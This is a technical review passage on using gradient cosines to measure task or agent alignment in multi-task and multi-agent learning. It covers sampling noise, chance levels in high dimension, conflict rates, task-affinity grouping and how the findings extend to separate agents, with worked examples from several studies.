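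*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues for the opposite practice. Its tasks are predictions about molecules, and the cosine between two tasks' gradients is supposed to reveal shared or competing mechanisms. On SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects in which every molecule has a label for every task, the gradient cosines correlated at 0.94 with an empirical measure of how the tasks relate. When the researchers divided the molecules so that the two tasks shared fewer of them, the correlation fell steadily. They attribute this to gradients from different molecules reflecting differences between the molecules as well as between the tasks.

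That is a real danger when one laboratory tested its tasks on antibiotics and another on cancer drugs. But if the division of SIDER was random, the subsets differ only by chance, and the fall must come from sampling. Shrinking all cosines by the same factor would not change their correlation with anything else, but uneven shrinkage, random scatter and the loss of the shared errors lower it. The shared errors may have contributed to the 0.94 if the empirical measure came from labels on the same molecules.

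### Small cosines in high dimension

Besides shrinking, a measured cosine scatters around its average. The amount of scatter can be estimated by taking one direction as the first axis and choosing the other at random. The cosine between them is then the first entry of the random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d, the same fraction as for the effect of a random move on a utility. For 7 billion variables, this is about 0.00001.

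A measured cosine of 0.08 between networks' gradients can be far too large to be chance and still be a tenth of the true value. A cosine can also be small compared with its maximum of 1 but large compared with chance. A true cosine of 0.006 means that agent 2 gets only 0.6% of its best possible gain when agent 1 chooses the move. In 7 billion dimensions, that is still about 500 times the typical effect of a random move of the same length.

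The number of parameters can overstate the effective number of dimensions, because gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. If 100 of a million parameters equally share 90% of the noise power, unrelated errors have cosines of about 0.09, as they would with roughly 120 equally noisy parameters. Measuring the chance level by experiment is therefore better than inferring it from the parameter count, which would give 0.001. One way to measure it is to compare gradients after randomly assigning the returns or labels to examples.

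### Cosines over the most-changed parameters

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how further training on harmless tasks weakens a language model's refusal of harmful requests. They suspected that some training examples push the model back towards its pretrained weights, from before safety training, so they compared the gradients of 500 examples with the *reversion direction*, the pretrained weights minus the safety-trained weights. The reversion direction is a difference between two sets of weights, not an agent's gradient, but the difficulty with dimension is the same.

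Over all parameters, the cosines were about 0.006. Bach and colleagues attribute this to high dimension, where they say vectors become nearly perpendicular whatever their underlying alignment. This is true only of unrelated vectors, since two vectors can have a cosine of 0.8 in any number of dimensions above one. It is also not clear that 0.006 is a chance value. They give the model's size as 7 billion parameters in some places and 1.5 billion in others. Even with the smaller number, 0.006 is more than 200 times 1/√d, the typical size of the cosine between random vectors in d dimensions, although it could be chance if the effective dimension were below about 30,000.

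Bach and colleagues then computed the cosine using only the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most within a chosen part of the network. The table shows the results for the last layer's value matrix, which is part of the attention mechanism. The last column gives the correlation between the length of an example's gradient and the example's cosine.

| Parameters included | Mean cosine, examples with the longest gradients | Mean cosine, examples with middling gradients | Correlation |
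|---|---|---|---|
| All in the matrix | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 most changed | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.41 |

The restriction makes the cosines about four times as large, and Bach and colleagues say the larger values are easier to interpret. But it also raises the chance level to 1/√1000, or about 0.03. For the full matrix, which has at least several hundred thousand entries, the chance level would be below 0.002. Relative to chance, the evidence of a common direction is weaker after the restriction, and the correlation has not improved.

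The restriction also changes what the cosine measures, because a cosine over a subset describes a step that changes only those parameters, whereas training changes the others too. For example, the vectors (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1) have a cosine of −0.19, but on the first entry alone, where the first vector is largest, their cosine is 1. If the other three entries also change, their disagreement outweighs the agreement on the first. Harmless rescalings of the weights, like those in Kim's experiments, can also change which parameters count as the most changed.

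The parameters that matter most to one agent may not be the ones that matter most to the other, so choosing a subset of parameters by the size of either agent's gradient favours that agent's view of the joint state. A subset is easier to defend if it is chosen for a reason independent of the measured gradients, such as a plan to train only the last layer.

The sign in this study is puzzling too. Training subtracts the gradient of the loss from the weights, so as Bach and colleagues write their formulas, a positive cosine with the reversion direction means that a training step moves the weights away from the pretrained model, the opposite of their hypothesis. They describe the directional results as preliminary, and their method for choosing training examples doesn't use those results.

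That method uses gradient length, which the cosine discards, and length did predict the outcome. The two models in the main comparison complied with 18.4% and 15.1% of harmful requests after training on the fifth of the examples with the longest gradients, and with 5.8% and 4.9% after training on examples with gradients of middling length. The examples with the longest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 54.6 in the middle group. A gradient averaged over fewer tokens is noisier, so part of its length may be noise.

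### Conflict rates and multi-task performance

*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) reports the largest test of whether negative cosines predict poor results. Scalarization means minimising a fixed weighted average of the losses, without correcting for conflict. Royer and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on several image collections. In CelebA, a network predicts 40 attributes of faces. In Taskonomy, it predicts properties of a scene, such as depth. In DomainNet, it recognises the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. During training with equal weights, they counted how often two tasks or styles had gradients with a negative cosine.

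Models with very high conflict rates usually performed poorly, for example at the beginning of training. Below that level, the conflict rate did not track performance. Conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training, while the loss was still falling steadily. On CelebA, this happened with and without PCGrad, and the late conflicts did not harm training or the final model.

Two mechanisms could produce this pattern. As training uses up the changes that benefit both agents, the true cosine falls towards −1. The gradients also become shorter relative to their noise, so the measured cosine moves towards zero and its sign becomes close to random. Counting negative cosines cannot distinguish these two effects, but comparing independent estimates of each gradient could.

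Training settings affected the conflict rate more than the network's size did. On Taskonomy, varying the learning rate produced 27 times as much variance in the conflict rate as varying the network's width. On DomainNet, varying the learning rate or the batch size produced more than five times as much as varying the width. Yet larger networks tended to gain more from joint training. As size increased, some combinations went from doing worse than separate networks to doing better, while the conflict rate hardly changed.

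Royer and colleagues also compared conflict-aware methods against fixed weights, which they either left equal or tuned with an automatic search. The table shows accuracy in percent. For CelebA, the tuned weights come from the better of two search methods.

| Test | Equal weights | Tuned weights | PCGrad | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, narrow network | 46.78 | 48.01 | 42.78 | 42.82 |
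| CelebA, 6 layers | 91.23 | 91.28 | 91.18 | 91.27 |
| CelebA, 9 layers | 91.17 | 91.25 | 91.14 | 91.22 |

The differences on CelebA are too small to rank the methods, as Royer and colleagues acknowledge. The differences on DomainNet are large, but Royer and colleagues point out that nobody designed PCGrad or CAGrad for images in different styles. They conclude that correcting conflicts at every step may not be worth the extra memory and time. Their evidence supports this for image recognition, and they do not claim it holds for every kind of learning.

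The conflict rate over a whole training run did show which styles fitted together badly. Quick drawings conflicted with the other styles unusually often at every network size, and they also stood out in the results of joint training. So a cosine can help to compare pairs within one set-up even when it doesn't predict how well a given run will end.

### Choosing which tasks to train together

Researchers with many tasks need to compare them in pairs to decide which should share a network. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, by Fifty and co-authors, does this with inter-task affinity, which measures how a gradient step on task i changes task j's loss. The step updates only the shared parameters, and task j's loss is then recomputed on the same batch. The researchers average the affinity over some or all training steps, and they found it effective for choosing groups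 of tasks that perform well together.

For a small step with learning rate η, the lookahead and the cosine are closely related:

affinity of i to j ≈ η × (length of gᵢ) × (length of gⱼ) × cos θ / (loss of j)

The affinity and the cosine have the same sign at each step, but their averages over training can differ greatly. Suppose two tasks have a cosine of 0.8 at half of the steps, where both gradients have length 1, and −0.8 at the other half, where both have length 0.1. If the loss stays the same, the mean cosine is zero, while the mean affinity is positive and depends almost entirely on the steps with the longer gradients. The affinity gives most weight to the steps that change the losses most, which seems right for predicting how much one task helps another.

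Reusing the batch makes the lookahead less noisy, but it introduces shared error, because a step fitted to particular images may help another task more on those images than on new ones. The success of the groupings shows that the affinity is informative despite this error, but not that a cosine from a single state would have chosen the same groups.

*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* reports that its averaged scores varied little between training runs but may differ in scale from the actual gains of joint training. Its score for a larger group is an average over pairs. If the optimiser has no momentum, this average equals, to first order, the score of the group's average gradient. An average over pairs cannot detect an effect that appears only when three tasks train together, for example because the network can fit any two of them but not all three.

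### Angles recorded during training

Several papers from 2026 recorded cosines during training, so they can be compared with the results. The clearest case is the language model that Fang and colleagues trained to be helpful and harmless. The table gives the cosines for the last third of training and the rewards for the last fifth, averaged over three runs of each version.

| Version | Mean cosine | Updates with a negative cosine | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward |
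|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.265 | 19.1% | 1.522 | 2.005 |
| Without removal of opposing components | 0.398 | 12.5% | 1.492 | 1.999 |
| Without moderation of lengths | 0.522 | 0% | 1.174 | 1.768 |
| Plain sum | 0.523 | 0% | 1.153 | 1.737 |

The version with the lowest cosine and the most conflicts earned the most of both rewards, and the version with the highest cosine earned the least. In the first third of training, all four versions had mean cosines between 0.66 and 0.69. One would expect the later differences if the better versions had used up more of the available joint gains. Four versions of one experiment cannot establish a general rule, but they are enough to refute the idea that a higher cosine during training means better joint results.

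Cosines near zero are harder to interpret. *Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) adapts a vision model to several tasks through a small set of shared, trainable matrices. The cosines between its tasks' gradients were near zero, lower than a competing method's, and varied little between batches. The researchers interpreted this as reduced interference. That may be correct, but independent noise would also bring the mean close to zero, with low variance in high dimension. Even if the true cosine is zero, the tasks neither help nor interfere with each other, to first order.

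Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*. They train models to predict how an environment will change, with extra objectives that encourage the models to learn lasting properties such as an object's mass. The mean gradient cosines were between 0.021 and 0.038, and between 34% and 41% of the individual cosines were negative. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, their spread was two to four times their mean. Dai and colleagues state that these local measurements "do not establish task-level synergy."

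Two extra objectives were tested in a simulation of balls connected by springs. The first makes the model's summaries of related episodes agree, and the second uses the summary of one episode to predict another. The prediction error was 0.172 with neither, 0.123 with the first alone, 0.168 with the second alone and 0.110 with both. Combining the objectives therefore reduced the error more than using either alone, which could not have been established from a cosine of 0.03.

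In *SynIB* (2026), the cosine was a poor guide for a different reason. The paper studies models that combine two kinds of input, such as images and sound. In its test problem, some examples can be solved from one input, while others require both because the answer depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. The cosines between the two groups' gradients stayed near zero, and the examples that required both inputs produced the strongest learning signal. This ruled out the explanation researchers had suspected, that the model fails on these examples because the other group's gradients interfere. The model's loss on them fell during training but rose on new examples of the same kind, because it had memorised a scarce set of cases without learning the rule. The cosine gave no warning of this because a gradient on the training data doesn't measure performance on other data.

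### Where conflict-aware updates help

Hattler and colleagues defend conflict-aware training with results from networks that solve equations from physics. Such a network has separate losses for violating the equation, the starting conditions and the boundary conditions. Their baseline, ConFIG, finds a direction that lowers all the losses to first order, but Adam can turn the update away from that direction because its running average usually gives 90% of its weight to earlier steps.

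The correction keeps only the entries of Adam's update whose signs agree with ConFIG's direction, and enlarges them to keep the update's total size about the same. On three equations, with ten random starts each, it reduced the error by 19% to 28% compared with Adam and ConFIG alone. This suggests that following a conflict-free direction more closely helps. But the correction also removes disagreements between old and new gradients. Those disagreements can slow training even with a single loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflict between losses.

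Solving equations may be a favourable case for methods that avoid gradient conflict. An exact solution satisfies the equation and all the conditions at once, so conflict between the losses hinders training from reaching a state that is best for all of them. When tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, there may be no such state. Avoiding conflict then mostly determines which compromise training reaches, and tuning the loss weights can do that too.

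Fang and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. When the two objectives conflicted, their method removed the part of the brevity gradient that opposed correctness. This correction raised accuracy from 65.46% to 66.66% when they also moderated the gradients' lengths, but without moderation the difference was only 0.11 percentage points. The correction's benefit therefore depended on the rest of the update, to an extent that could not have been determined from a measured cosine.

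### From tasks in one network to separate agents

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that share one network. The tasks correspond to agents and the shared weights to the joint state, so the geometry is the same, but several findings depend on the tasks sharing weights.

The results on sampling noise and dimension apply to any estimated gradients, including those of separate agents. The earlier warnings about large steps and about cosines that fall as joint gains run out also apply.

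The findings about capacity do not carry over from tasks in a shared network to separate agents. Two tasks may conflict only because a small network can't represent both solutions, and a larger network can then end the conflict. Two agents who want the same parcel of land will still want it if both get larger networks. A conflict may also have a different effect between agents. In a shared network, every step on one task changes the weights that the other task uses. An agent with its own network changes only its own weights, so its effect on another agent depends on the own-control part of the dot product. The success of tuned task weights also assumes a trainer who controls the whole network, which independent agents may not have.

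Two agents' gradients do not give a meaningful gradient cosine if each is taken with respect to that agent's own network weights. The seventeenth weight in one network and the seventeenth in the other, for example, are different variables of the joint state. If the networks have the same design, a program can still compute a cosine, because the gradients have the same number of entries. However, reordering the internal units of one network would change the result without changing either agent's behaviour.

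The correct calculation uses each agent's utility gradient with respect to both networks. One can estimate how agent 1's return depends on agent 2's weights by multiplying that return by the gradient of the log-probability of agent 2's actions. This requires access to agent 2's policy, which a researcher running a simulation has but a competing firm normally doesn't. The estimate is likely to be noisy if agent 2 only slightly affects agent 1's return, because chance and every other agent's actions affect it too.

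No published study appears to have checked the gradient cosine between separate agents against an independent measure of how far their interests agree. The experiments with FCGrad, AgA and the two regression agents did not include this comparison.

Small games allow a rough check without any training. When both players choose each option with probability 1/2, the gradient cosine can be compared with the correlation between their payoffs over the four outcomes, on which Sourbut and colleagues' global measure depends. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the cosine is −0.72 and the correlation is −0.69. For the vendors, the cosine is −0.60 and the correlation is −0.04. The two numbers would be equal if each payoff were a sum of separate terms, one for each player's choice. The vendors' payoffs also depend on whether they choose the same site, which both want to avoid. This common interest raises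 the correlation, but at these probabilities it affects only the curvature of the payoffs, not their gradients.

A proper validation would train agents on many such games with known payoffs, estimate the cosines from separate samples, and compare them with both the payoff correlation and the joint gains still available. These two standards can give different results. Agents with similar goals have correlated payoffs, but no joint gains remain once they reach their best compromise.
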